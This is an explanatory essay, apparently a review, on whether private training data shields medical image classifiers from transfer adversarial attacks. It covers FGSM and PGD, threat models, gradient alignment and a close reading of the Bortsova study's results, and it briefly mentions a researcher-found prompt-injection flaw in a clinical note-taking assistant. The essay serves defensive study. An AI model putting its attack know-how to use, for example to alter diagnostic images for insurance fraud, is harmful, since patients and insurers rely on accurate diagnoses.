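# Does private training data protect medical AI from outside attackers?

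## The claim and the attack it concerns

Hospitals and clinics use machine-learning systems to read medical images, for instance to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. An attacker can sometimes make such a system give a wrong answer by altering an image very slightly in a calculated pattern. The altered image, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a doctor, but the system's answer may switch from healthy to diseased or the reverse. The attacker needs a model to calculate the pattern. Without access to the system under attack (the target model), they can train a substitute (a surrogate model), use it to prepare the altered image, and hope that the target makes the same mistake. The success of this method, called a transfer attack, depends partly on whether the two models were trained on the same data.

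The claim that private data helps protect medical AI comes from *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* by Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2021. Bortsova and colleagues ran transfer attacks on classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue, and concluded that a system built on private development data is "less susceptible to adversarial attacks" than one built on public data. Development data are the images and labels a developer uses to train and tune a model, excluding those kept for testing. The conclusion assumes that the attacker is "an external party who cannot access the private data" and that the systems are otherwise equal.

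The claim depends heavily on those assumptions. An employee of the developer, or of a hospital that supplied the images, can train a surrogate on the exact data the target learned from, so a private dataset protects against that person no better than a public one. It may also fail to protect against an outsider, who may obtain the unpublished data or collect similar data.

The requirement that the systems be equal in other respects is probably the hardest to meet in practice. Many medical systems start with a network pre-trained on a large general collection, such as ImageNet (a set of labelled everyday photographs), which developers then train further, or fine-tune, on the medical task. Suppose one developer has private scans but starts from a popular pre-trained network, while another uses public scans and trains from scratch. The claim does not cover this comparison, and the same study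 found that shared pre-training can make transfer attacks far more effective.

The claim is also only comparative. Targets in the study still did markedly worse under attack even when the surrogate had learned from different data. The researchers also didn't use a truly private dataset. They simulated one by splitting public datasets in two, so that target and surrogate could learn from different patients. They use the word "suggest" for their claim, which seems about right.

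Techniques that keep patient data confidential during training do not necessarily make the finished model secure, according to *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026), an account of research at Florida Atlantic University. A developer who advertises privacy protection has therefore not made the claim at issue here, let alone shown it to be true.

### How a transfer attack works

A classifier turns an image x into a score for each possible diagnosis. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce a loss function L, which measures how far those scores are from the correct label y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the same loss.

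The attacker begins by collecting labelled images of the right kind and training a surrogate f′, with weights θ′, to do the target's job. Then the attacker takes the image that the target is to misread and computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to that image. The gradient holds one number for every pixel value, and the sign of the number shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses nothing but the signs:

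x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f′(x; θ′), y))

Every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the surrogate's loss. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any one value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no value ends up more than ε from where it started. The attacker then submits the altered image to the target.

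The budgets are small. Bortsova and colleagues settled on ε = 0.02 for images whose intensities ran from −1 to 1, which is one per cent of the range, or about two and a half grey levels out of 255 in an ordinary digital image. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01. Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. The retinal photographs in the study measured 512 by 512, or more than 260,000 pixels. One long-standing explanation is that neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes in the worst direction add up to a large change in the output. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces this explanation to early work by Goodfellow. The direction is essential, since the same pixel changes did almost no harm at that budget when Bortsova and colleagues moved them to random positions in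 the image.

The formula uses the surrogate model's gradient and nothing from the target, so the attack succeeds only to the extent that the two models err in the same direction.

Researchers mostly measure success by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The attacked AUC is the AUC on altered images. It can fall below 0.5, which means the attack has made the model score healthy cases above diseased ones more often than not.

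Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers from public data and attacked each with projected gradient descent (PGD), once using the target's own weights (a white-box attack) and once using adversarial images made with a separately trained surrogate model (a transfer attack).

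| Images | AUC, clean | AUC, transfer attack | AUC, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.910 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.937 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Skin-lesion photographs | 0.858 | 0.071 | 0.000 |

Under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker, these figures suggest that an attacker hardly needs the target's weights. The surrogate and target had the same architecture, started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and learned from the same medical data (data parity). Bortsova and colleagues noted that every earlier transfer study they knew of in medical imaging had assumed data parity. The 2018 results were probably too pessimistic as a forecast for systems with private data, where the surrogate and target learn from different data (data disparity).

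### Attacks outside the claim

A white-box attack uses no surrogate. The attacker puts the target's own f and θ into the formula, and can do so regardless of where the target's training images came from. A model is open to this kind of attack if it has leaked or if it runs on a computer the attacker controls.

In a query attack, the attacker needs only the target's outputs. The attacker submits many inputs and uses the outputs either to guide the alteration directly or to train a surrogate that imitates the target. Bortsova and colleagues did not test these attacks, so their conclusion does not cover an attacker who can query the system.

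They also set aside manipulation that changes what an image shows, such as painting a tumour into a healthy scan or removing one from a diseased scan. They thought adversarial examples, which leave the medical content unchanged, were the likelier threat, because convincing edits of content are hard to control and may need a lot of training data. That judgement dates from around 2020, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

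### The attacker the study assumed

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Bortsova and colleagues wrote theirs out in full and remarked that, to their knowledge, no earlier published robustness study in medical imaging had done so. Their attacker wants any wrong answer and can change only the input, and only after the system is in use. The change must be subtle or invisible to the eye. The attacker cannot query the target or see its weights. Across experiments, the researchers varied whether the surrogate matched the target in architecture, development data and pre-training. They also assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network, without any resizing, compression or checking that a hospital's software might do first.

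An attack that seeks "any wrong answer" is untargeted, but a fraudster usually wants a particular answer. For the retinal and lymph-node tasks, these goals are the same because each task has only two possible answers. The chest X-ray classifier chose among fourteen findings and "no finding", and the study did not measure how well private data protects against an attacker who wants it to report one specific disease.

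The limit on visibility is a rough judgment. The researchers picked ε = 0.02 as the largest change that still seemed subtle to them in all three kinds of image, though they could already see it faintly on chest X-rays. They thought a blinded test with medical experts would be the best way to judge visibility, but did not run one. If no human looks at the image before the model processes it, an attacker could make larger changes.

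The ban on queries is the assumption most generous to the defender, and whether it holds depends on who is attacking.

### Who might attack, and from where

Money is the recurring motive in the literature. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, places this motive mainly in American insurance claims, where doctors and hospitals want to be paid, insurers want to pay less, and software increasingly decides the outcome. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. Much of it is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. In greyer cases, doctors can tailor a claim to what the algorithm rewards without lying. For example, a professional society for hormone specialists advised its members not to bill under the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers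 tend to reject the combination, and to bill for the component diseases instead.

In their main example, an insurer pays for a mole removal only after a melanoma classifier has examined a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer can check that each photograph belongs to the right patient because medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, as Finlayson and colleagues had noted in 2018. An adversarial example passes that check because it still shows the patient's own mole. If the dermatologist alters only borderline cases, a human reviewer may be unable to say that the classifier got them wrong.

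Others may also have reasons to alter medical data. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures the improvement the company hopes for. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery. A doctor might word a record so that a risk model allows an opioid prescription she believes her patient needs. Murder is an unlikely motive because, as Finlayson told the news site Axios, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

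In 2019, much of this was a forecast about insurers. By August 2026, a pilot programme was using AI to decide on Medicare approvals in six American states (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). One patient, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, learned only after a third refusal that AI had made the decision. The article reports no altered images, but such a programme gives even honest doctors a reason to find out what the AI responds to.

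Most of these people work in health care, and Bortsova and colleagues stress that this kind of fraud would be easier because the attacker is already inside the system. Whether that defeats the claim depends on which system the attacker is inside. A dermatologist in private practice has no more access to a developer's training images than a stranger, so she counts as external in that respect. But she submits images every week and sees which insurance claims are approved, so she can query the target, which is not allowed under the threat model. A teaching hospital that contributed scans to the developer does not meet the condition on training data. An insurer that runs the classifier on its own machines may have its weights.

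Fewer kinds of attacker meet every condition. One candidate is a patient who alters his own examination results to support a false insurance claim, a possibility Ma, Niu and colleagues raise in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). Another is a criminal who has broken into a hospital's image network without reaching the developer. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask two questions, both about users rather than strangers: whether users have a motive to manipulate the output, and whether they could change the input without detection.

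### The record of real attacks

As of late 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial example against an AI system in clinical use. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that such attacks had not yet appeared in health care. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026) still treats malicious use as a theoretical possibility and describes its aim as exposing failures "before they occur in deployed clinical systems".

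Several reports describe related problems, but none documents a real attack that used a calculated change to a medical image. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) records a research study whose images were synthetic from the start. Karolinska Institutet (2026) described how coordinated patients with scripted histories could contaminate the records that later train medical AI, but the researchers emphasised that this was hypothetical. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) found serious flaws in a real product, an AI note-taking assistant that documented visits for more than two million patients a week. HiddenLayer's own researchers did the probing, and they used hidden instructions to the assistant rather than altered images.

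One web page describes exactly this attack. An unsigned *Incident Report* on a site called AI Security Wire alleges that an intruder altered several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England, and that this was confirmed in May 2026. The report should not count as evidence, because it names neither the trust nor the vendor and no independent confirmation has surfaced.

It is hard to judge how much the lack of reported attacks proves. Attackers design these alterations to escape notice, and in 2018 Finlayson and colleagues observed that American health care had no universally shared way to verify that data had arrived unchanged. Regulators may also hold unpublished reports. Still, criminals have had simpler methods available. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which processes laboratory tests for London hospitals. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*,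 the attack sharply cut the company's capacity to process tests and led to cancelled appointments across south-east London, and the attackers stole data.

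## Why an attack prepared on different data works less well

An attack prepared on one set of training images still works on a model trained on another set, but less often. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the drop on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half of its 60,000 training images, and network A′, which had the same design as A, on the other half. All three misread about 2% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then altered test digits to fool each network and tested the altered digits on the other two.

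| Altered digits prepared on | Errors by A (first half) | Errors by B (first half) | Errors by A′ (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| A′ | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of equal strength | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Digits altered to fool A also fooled B, which shared its training images, far more often than they fooled A′, which shared its design. Sharing the training images therefore mattered more here than sharing the design. But even between networks trained on different halves of the data, the attack did roughly ten or more times as much harm as noise. These were small networks on an easy task. The table shows the stronger of two attacks. The weaker one, which used the smallest alterations that fooled A, produced an error rate of 26.2% on B and only 5.9% on A′.

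### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain such results with a short derivation. Let g_T be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image. For a small change δ to the image, the loss rises by approximately

δ · g_T

which means multiplying each pixel's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. The attacker doesn't know g_T, but has the surrogate's gradient, g_S, and moves the image a distance ε in that direction:

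δ = ε · g_S / |g_S|

Substituting this into the first expression gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (g_S · g_T) / |g_S| = ε · |g_T| · cos θ

Here ε is the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), not the per-pixel limit used earlier. The length of the target's gradient, |g_T|, measures how steeply the target's loss can climb from this image. θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A negative cosine means the alteration pushes the target towards the correct answer.

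An attacker with the target's own weights has θ = 0 and gets the full rise, ε · |g_T|, so cos θ is the fraction of this white-box effect that a surrogate can produce. Under a per-pixel limit, as in the fast gradient sign method, the effect depends instead on how often the two gradients have the same sign, with more weight on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

Keeping the training images private can only affect the cosine. The target model is the same whether or not its developer publishes them, so |g_T| stays the same and the model is just as fragile.

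Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. Surrogate-target pairs with a higher cosine also had a higher ratio of transfer-attack errors to white-box errors. They confirmed their main findings on software that detects malicious Android apps.

Later experiments mostly agree. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that trains several image filters so that their gradients diverge. Attacks prepared on one filter then rarely worked on another, but the training also pushed the filters' outputs apart, so the diverging gradients may not fully explain the result. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained to resist attack. Similarity in what the models were sensitive to was near zero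 among the ordinary classifiers and consistently positive among the resistant ones. Attacks also transferred more readily among the resistant ones.

*FlyHack* (2026) is a clear exception, because its attacks often transferred despite a low cosine. It covers fifty models built on the wiring of a fly's visual system and six conventional networks. The average cosine was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between conventional networks of the same size, yet attacks at a fixed budget transferred 61% and 50% of the time, respectively. An attack can succeed with a low positive cosine if the target's gradient is steep, because its effect depends on the cosine multiplied by the steepness. That can't explain success at a negative average cosine. There, either the average hides well-aligned cases or the change to the input is too large for the straight-line approximation. The cosine is useful for explaining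 why transfer weakens, but finding out how often attacks transfer still requires running them.

### What separately trained models share

Two random directions in a space of 260,000 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, so models trained on separate images must have something in common if an attack on one also works on another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the data instead.

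"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any quantity computed from an image, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the image can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, including non-robust ones, which people may be unable to see.

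Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they picked the new class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of each image consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

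Those patterns belong to the population the photographs come from, not just to one set of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect models trained on independent samples to learn similar fragile features and be vulnerable to the same alterations. In support, they found that among five network designs trained on the relabelled images, those that learned the most from the images were also fooled most often by attacks from the original network.

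Some researchers dispute parts of this account. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit no predictive feature, so some of these errors are quirks of one model. However, he designed his examples not to transfer, which fits the explanation of transfer quite well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features should be called useful. According to the review of the debate in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), critics have found that these features help in ordinary training with labels but do poorly in self-supervised and transfer learning. That is a serious objection to a general theory of features, but it matters less here because an attacker only needs two classifiers to have learned the same fragile pattern from labelled images.

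Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the similarity between models in another way. A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer changes. They moved test digits in an adversarial direction and measured the distance to one network's boundary and the gap between that boundary and the other network's. The average distance to the first boundary was 1.64, while the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. Their attack moved each digit by up to 5, easily enough to cross both.

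They compared different kinds of model and did not vary the training images, so the 0.32 does not measure the effect of private data. The geometry may explain why the larger alterations in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues raised the error rate on A′ from 5.9% to 43%. If different training data moves the target's boundary a little farther away, an alteration that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary will fall short of the target's, but a larger one can still cross it. Private data should then protect best when the attacker has to keep the alteration very small.

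### A toy example

A made-up example can illustrate the effect of sample size, though it does not model any real system. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a common part u, which reflects the population, and random noise, which reflects which images the developer happened to collect. The noise has an average squared length of v/N, where N is the number of training images, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. The target and surrogate are trained on N_T and N_S images, and their noise is independent.

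In a space with very many dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to u. The product g_T · g_S is then about |u|², and the squared length of each gradient is about |u|² + v/N. The cosine is therefore

cos θ ≈ |u|² / √((|u|² + v/N_T)(|u|² + v/N_S))

The table assumes |u|² = 1 and an N for which v/N = 1. Its last two columns show how much a change of length 1 raises the target's loss, first using a surrogate trained on the target's own data and then using one trained on separate data.

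| Target's images | Surrogate's images | Cosine | Rise, same data | Rise, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4N | 4N | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| N | N/2 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| N | unlimited | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

When the attacker and the target each have N images, using separate data halves the effect of the attack, from 1.41 to 0.71. When each has four times as many, it reduces the effect by only about a fifth, from 1.12 to 0.89. A larger dataset therefore makes the target less vulnerable to an attacker who has its data, but more vulnerable to an outsider whose own dataset has also grown.

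An outsider with half as much data does only somewhat worse. The last row is more encouraging for the developer, since even an outsider with unlimited data reaches only 0.71 of the full effect. This is because part of the target's gradient comes from images the outsider has never seen.

### Does the protection shrink as datasets grow?

If both datasets sample the same population, the toy example predicts that privacy protects less as they get larger. There is a related mathematical result for linear classifiers. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider two such classifiers trained on independent samples of n cases each. They prove that, with high probability, a single direction exists that is adversarial for both classifiers on at least this share of each training set:

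1 − 2ρ − 2BR/√n − 4√(ln n / n)

ρ is the share of training cases that a classifier fails to get right with confidence, B limits the size of its weights, and R limits the size of the inputs. The last two terms are the price of having separate samples, and both shrink as n grows. The final term alone takes off 12 percentage points at 10,000 cases and 1.5 at a million. The result has a catch for anyone applying it to private data, since the proof constructs the shared direction from both training sets. It shows that a common weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find it.

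Measurements on face-recognition models partly support this. According to *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018), attacks transferred less well when the surrogate model was trained on fewer images, and dataset size mattered more than network structure.

Demontis and colleagues found that simple, strongly regularised surrogates (models that training keeps from fitting every detail) worked about as well with 20% of the data as with all of it. In the toy example, regularisation reduces v, so an attacker can partly make up for a small dataset by regularising the surrogate more strongly. They also found that surrogates whose loss changed a lot from one training sample to another produced attacks that transferred poorly, as expected if sampling noise is the obstacle.

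A direct test of the prediction would enlarge two separate samples of the same population together, keep everything else fixed, and measure how often attacks transfer. None of the evidence above quite does this, and no such results seem to exist, perhaps because few researchers separate the data at all. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports that most published transfer attacks let the surrogate and target share training data, and argues that this gives a false picture of the threat. The prediction is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate for a medical system.

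The protection probably would not vanish completely, either. The toy example treats two models with the same data as identical, but real training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested the effect of these choices in speech recognition. Attacks prepared on a surrogate that was trained on the target's own data, and differed only in the random seed, still fell 8 to 9 percentage points of word error rate short of a white-box attack. The target had a defence designed to block transfer, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary model. The effect of this randomness needn't shrink as datasets grow, but it also protects models built on public data, so a developer can't count it as a benefit of keeping data private.

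High accuracy doesn't guarantee that models are similar, either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well but arranged the classes quite differently in their internal representations. In one model, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other they lay between cars and horses. The study didn't compare the models' gradients or measure how well attacks transfer between them.

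### A different sample or a different population

So far both datasets have come from the same population, as when one hospital's images are divided at random. But two hospitals may differ in their patients, cameras and the way their doctors assign labels. The common part of the gradient then differs between the two models. It is u_T for the target and u_S for the surrogate, and the cosine between the models' gradients can't exceed the cosine between u_T and u_S, however many images either side collects. If that limit is 0.6, the cosine in the toy example is 0.30 with N images each and 0.48 with four times as many.

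More data from the same population reduces sampling noise, and so does combining several surrogates. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) proves that the bound on transfer error tightens as the number of surrogates grows, if the surrogates and target are drawn from the same distribution of models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) drops that assumption. It splits the attacker's error into the error on the surrogates and a gap between surrogates and target, which widens when the two come from different distributions. An attacker in that position needs data more like the target's, because adding more of the same data won't help much.

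*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports, as one would expect, that attacks on systems that interpret data from body-worn sensors carried over well between models, and between models trained on different people, but poorly between datasets from different distributions.

In extreme cases, attacks can fail to transfer at all. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell threes from sevens, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then added an artificial marker to two central pixels. It predicted the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it. Each model remained easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other. A private medical dataset could have a similar effect if its images contained a predictive trace of a particular scanner that public images lacked. A developer is unlikely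 to want to rely on this, because a model that depends on such a trace may also fail at another hospital.

Bortsova and colleagues split public collections to stand in for private data, so their experiments mostly measure the effect of a different sample. A real private archive would often differ in population too, and may protect better than they measured. But the protection that comes from a different sample may be weaker for a developer with a much larger archive, if the attacker can also collect many similar images.

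Attacks can still succeed when the surrogate and target were trained on data from different populations. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images on different kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces or wholly synthetic ones. In matched comparisons under one of their two attacks, the success rate was 19 percentage points higher when surrogate and target had been trained on the same kind. The average surrogate fooled a target 7% of the time with one attack and 20% with the other. But when they chose the most successful surrogate and attack for each image, success averaged 64%, even after they excluded every surrogate that shared the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. A real attacker who couldn't see the target's outputs wouldn't know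 which surrogate and attack to choose, so 64% is an upper limit for that pool of surrogates rather than a forecast.

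## Retinal, chest and lymph-node images: the main experiment

Bortsova and colleagues repeated Szegedy and colleagues' comparison on medical images instead of handwritten digits, using much larger networks. They attacked each target with surrogates trained on the target's own training images and with surrogates trained on other patients' images. The difference between the two sets of results is the evidence for their claim about private data.

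### Design

All the images came from public collections. The 88,702 retinal photographs are from a competition on the website Kaggle, and the classifier had to identify diabetic eye disease advanced enough to need referral. The 112,120 chest X-rays are from ChestX-Ray14, a collection released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the classifier scored each one for fourteen findings and for "no finding". The 327,680 tissue images are small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier had to detect whether the centre of each patch contained breast cancer that had spread to the node.

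After setting aside test images, the researchers randomly split the development data by patient into two halves, d1 and d2, so that nobody's images appeared in both. They also drew a random half of d2 and a random tenth of d1 to study the effect of smaller datasets.

| Task | d1 | d2 | Half of d2 | Tenth of d1 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 39,030 | 39,028 | 19,514 | 3,906 | 10,644 |
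| Chest | 43,657 | 42,867 | 23,666 | 3,989 | 25,596 |
| Tissue | 147,456 | 147,456 | 73,728 | 14,892 | 32,768 |

Every target in the main experiment was trained on d1. A surrogate trained on d1 represents an attacker who downloaded the public dataset the developer used. A surrogate trained on d2 represents an outsider with as many images as the developer, but from different patients. A surrogate trained on half of d2 represents an outsider with fewer images.

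Two widely used network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, served as both targets and surrogates, so only some target-surrogate pairs shared a design. All the networks in this experiment started from random weights. The attacks were FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.02.

### The effect of separate data

The table gives the target's AUC. Each attacked figure is an average of four results, from two attacks on each of two targets.

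| Surrogate's design | Surrogate's data | Retina | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | d1 (shared) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | d2 (separate) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | half of d2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | d1 (shared) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | d2 (separate) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | half of d2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

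When the attacker used the target's network design, training the surrogate on separate data (d2) instead of shared data (d1) raised the target's AUC under attack in all three tasks. In the retinal task, the attack lowered the target's AUC by 0.42 with shared data and 0.30 with separate data, so using separate data reduced the loss by 29%. The reduction was 30% for chest X-rays and 57% for lymph-node tissue.

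Most of the harm remained in two of the three tasks. An AUC of 0.56 is close to guessing, so a retinal classifier trained on private data would still be nearly useless on images altered this way.

These figures come from tests in which the attacker altered every image, healthy and diseased. A fraudster would alter only some images, and would want to know how often altering one changes the system's answer. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases and not on the score at which a clinic would act.

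Halving the outsider's dataset severely weakened the retinal attack (0.56 to 0.75), slightly weakened the chest attack (0.56 to 0.59), and slightly strengthened the tissue attack (0.67 to 0.65). It reduced the retinal attack's effect by nearly two thirds, compared with just under a fifth in the toy example above.

A plausible explanation is that the retinal surrogate had not learned its task well. Retinal networks that start from random weights seem to need many images. Those trained on the tenth of d1 reached a clean AUC of only 0.61, against 0.86 for those trained on all of it. A surrogate trained on 19,514 images probably falls between the two, and a model that recognises the disease poorly will tend to produce poor attacks on one that recognises it well. If this explanation is right, the figure of 0.75 partly reflects a weak attacker, who might do much better by starting from a pre-trained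 network.

### Different network designs

Bortsova and colleagues write in their abstract that the loss of attack performance from using separate data is "further amplified by difference in the model architecture". This is right in one sense, because an attacker who lacked both the data and the network design did worse in all three tasks than one who lacked only the data.

In this experiment, private data protected less when the designs differed, although a reader could take the statement to mean the opposite. With the same design, private data raised the AUC under attack by 0.12 for the retina, 0.08 for the chest and 0.26 for lymph-node tissue. With a different design, the gains were 0.11, 0.01 and 0.03. The researchers note in their results that, when the designs differed, private data made a substantial difference only for the retina.

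For chest and tissue systems, private data therefore added very little protection against an attacker who had guessed the wrong network design. It added more against one who had guessed correctly, which may not be difficult when many developers choose from a few popular networks. In both tasks, a difference in design weakened the attack more than a difference in data.

### The "30–40%" figure

The study's discussion section reports a "30–40% increase in AUC" for the attacked retinal and tissue models when the surrogate learned from separate patients. This figure directly follows a sentence about datasets of equal size, but it doesn't match the equal-size results, where AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.56 and from 0.41 to 0.67, relative increases of 27% and 63%.

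The researchers also express each attacked AUC as a share of the clean AUC, which is probably the source of the quoted range. On that scale, the tissue models gained 30 percentage points, from 47% to 77%, while the retinal models gained only 14, from 51% to 65%. The retinal gain rose to 37 points when the surrogate had the half-sized dataset. The quoted range therefore seems to combine a tissue result at equal size with a retinal result at half size. Citing it as the effect of separate data alone would overstate the average retinal effect by more than a factor of two.

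### Results for individual networks

Averaging hides a large difference between network designs in the retinal task. The study's supplement lists each pair separately, and the table below gives the target's AUC first with shared data, then with separate data.

| Surrogate | Target | FGSM, shared → separate | PGD, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.74 |
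| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.78 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.53 → 0.51 |

Training the surrogate on separate data greatly weakened attacks prepared on Inception-v3 but hardly affected those prepared on DenseNet-121. Bortsova and colleagues write that, for both designs, separate data made networks substantially less susceptible to attacks from surrogates of the same design. For DenseNet-121 in the retinal task, however, this was true only when the surrogate had the half-sized dataset. The attacker chooses the surrogate, and one who happened to pick DenseNet-121 would have lost almost nothing by training on other patients' retinal images.

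The difference between the two designs may be due to chance, however, because the researchers trained only one network for each combination of design and dataset. A single unrepresentative Inception-v3 network trained on d2 could explain the whole pattern. Every figure in the study has the same problem, since nobody can tell from one training run how much the results would vary. The researchers released their code and all the trained models, so others could check this fairly easily.

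The chest results are more consistent. Separate data raised the attacked AUC by 0.06 to 0.13 in all four pairs with the same design. An earlier version of the study provides an informal check with more accurate chest networks, which had a clean AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. In that version, Bortsova and colleagues reported that separate data raised the attacked AUC from 0.55 to 0.64, almost the same gain as in the final version.

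The tissue results show the largest gains for pairs with the same design, between 0.15 and 0.36, but some are odd. Against the Inception-v3 target, DenseNet-121 surrogates did slightly more harm with separate data than with shared data, and more still with half as much separate data. For FGSM, the target's AUC was 0.72 with shared data, 0.70 with separate data, and 0.64 with half as much separate data. Differences between training runs might explain this, but the study gives no way to check.

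The supplement also seems to contain an error. For Inception-v3 surrogates in the tissue task, the four results for d2 are identical to those for half of d2. The researchers probably copied one set of figures by mistake or tested the same network twice, though it could be a coincidence. The half-sized tissue result therefore depends on DenseNet-121 alone. If the d2 figures are the wrong ones, the headline tissue result of 0.67 would also change, although the DenseNet-121 pairs independently support it with results of 0.69 and 0.70.

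A developer planning for a capable outside attacker should probably look at the most damaging attack on each target instead of the average. The next table shows the lowest AUC for each target across both attacks and both surrogate designs.

| Task | Target | Clean | Lowest, shared data | Lowest, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Inception-v3 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Retina | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
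| Chest | Inception-v3 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Chest | DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Tissue | Inception-v3 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Tissue | DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Separate data helped five of the six targets by this measure. This supports the claim better than the averages do, because the measure assumes the attacker uses the best available method in both situations. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know which method is best, so a typical attack would do less harm than these figures indicate.

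### Small private datasets

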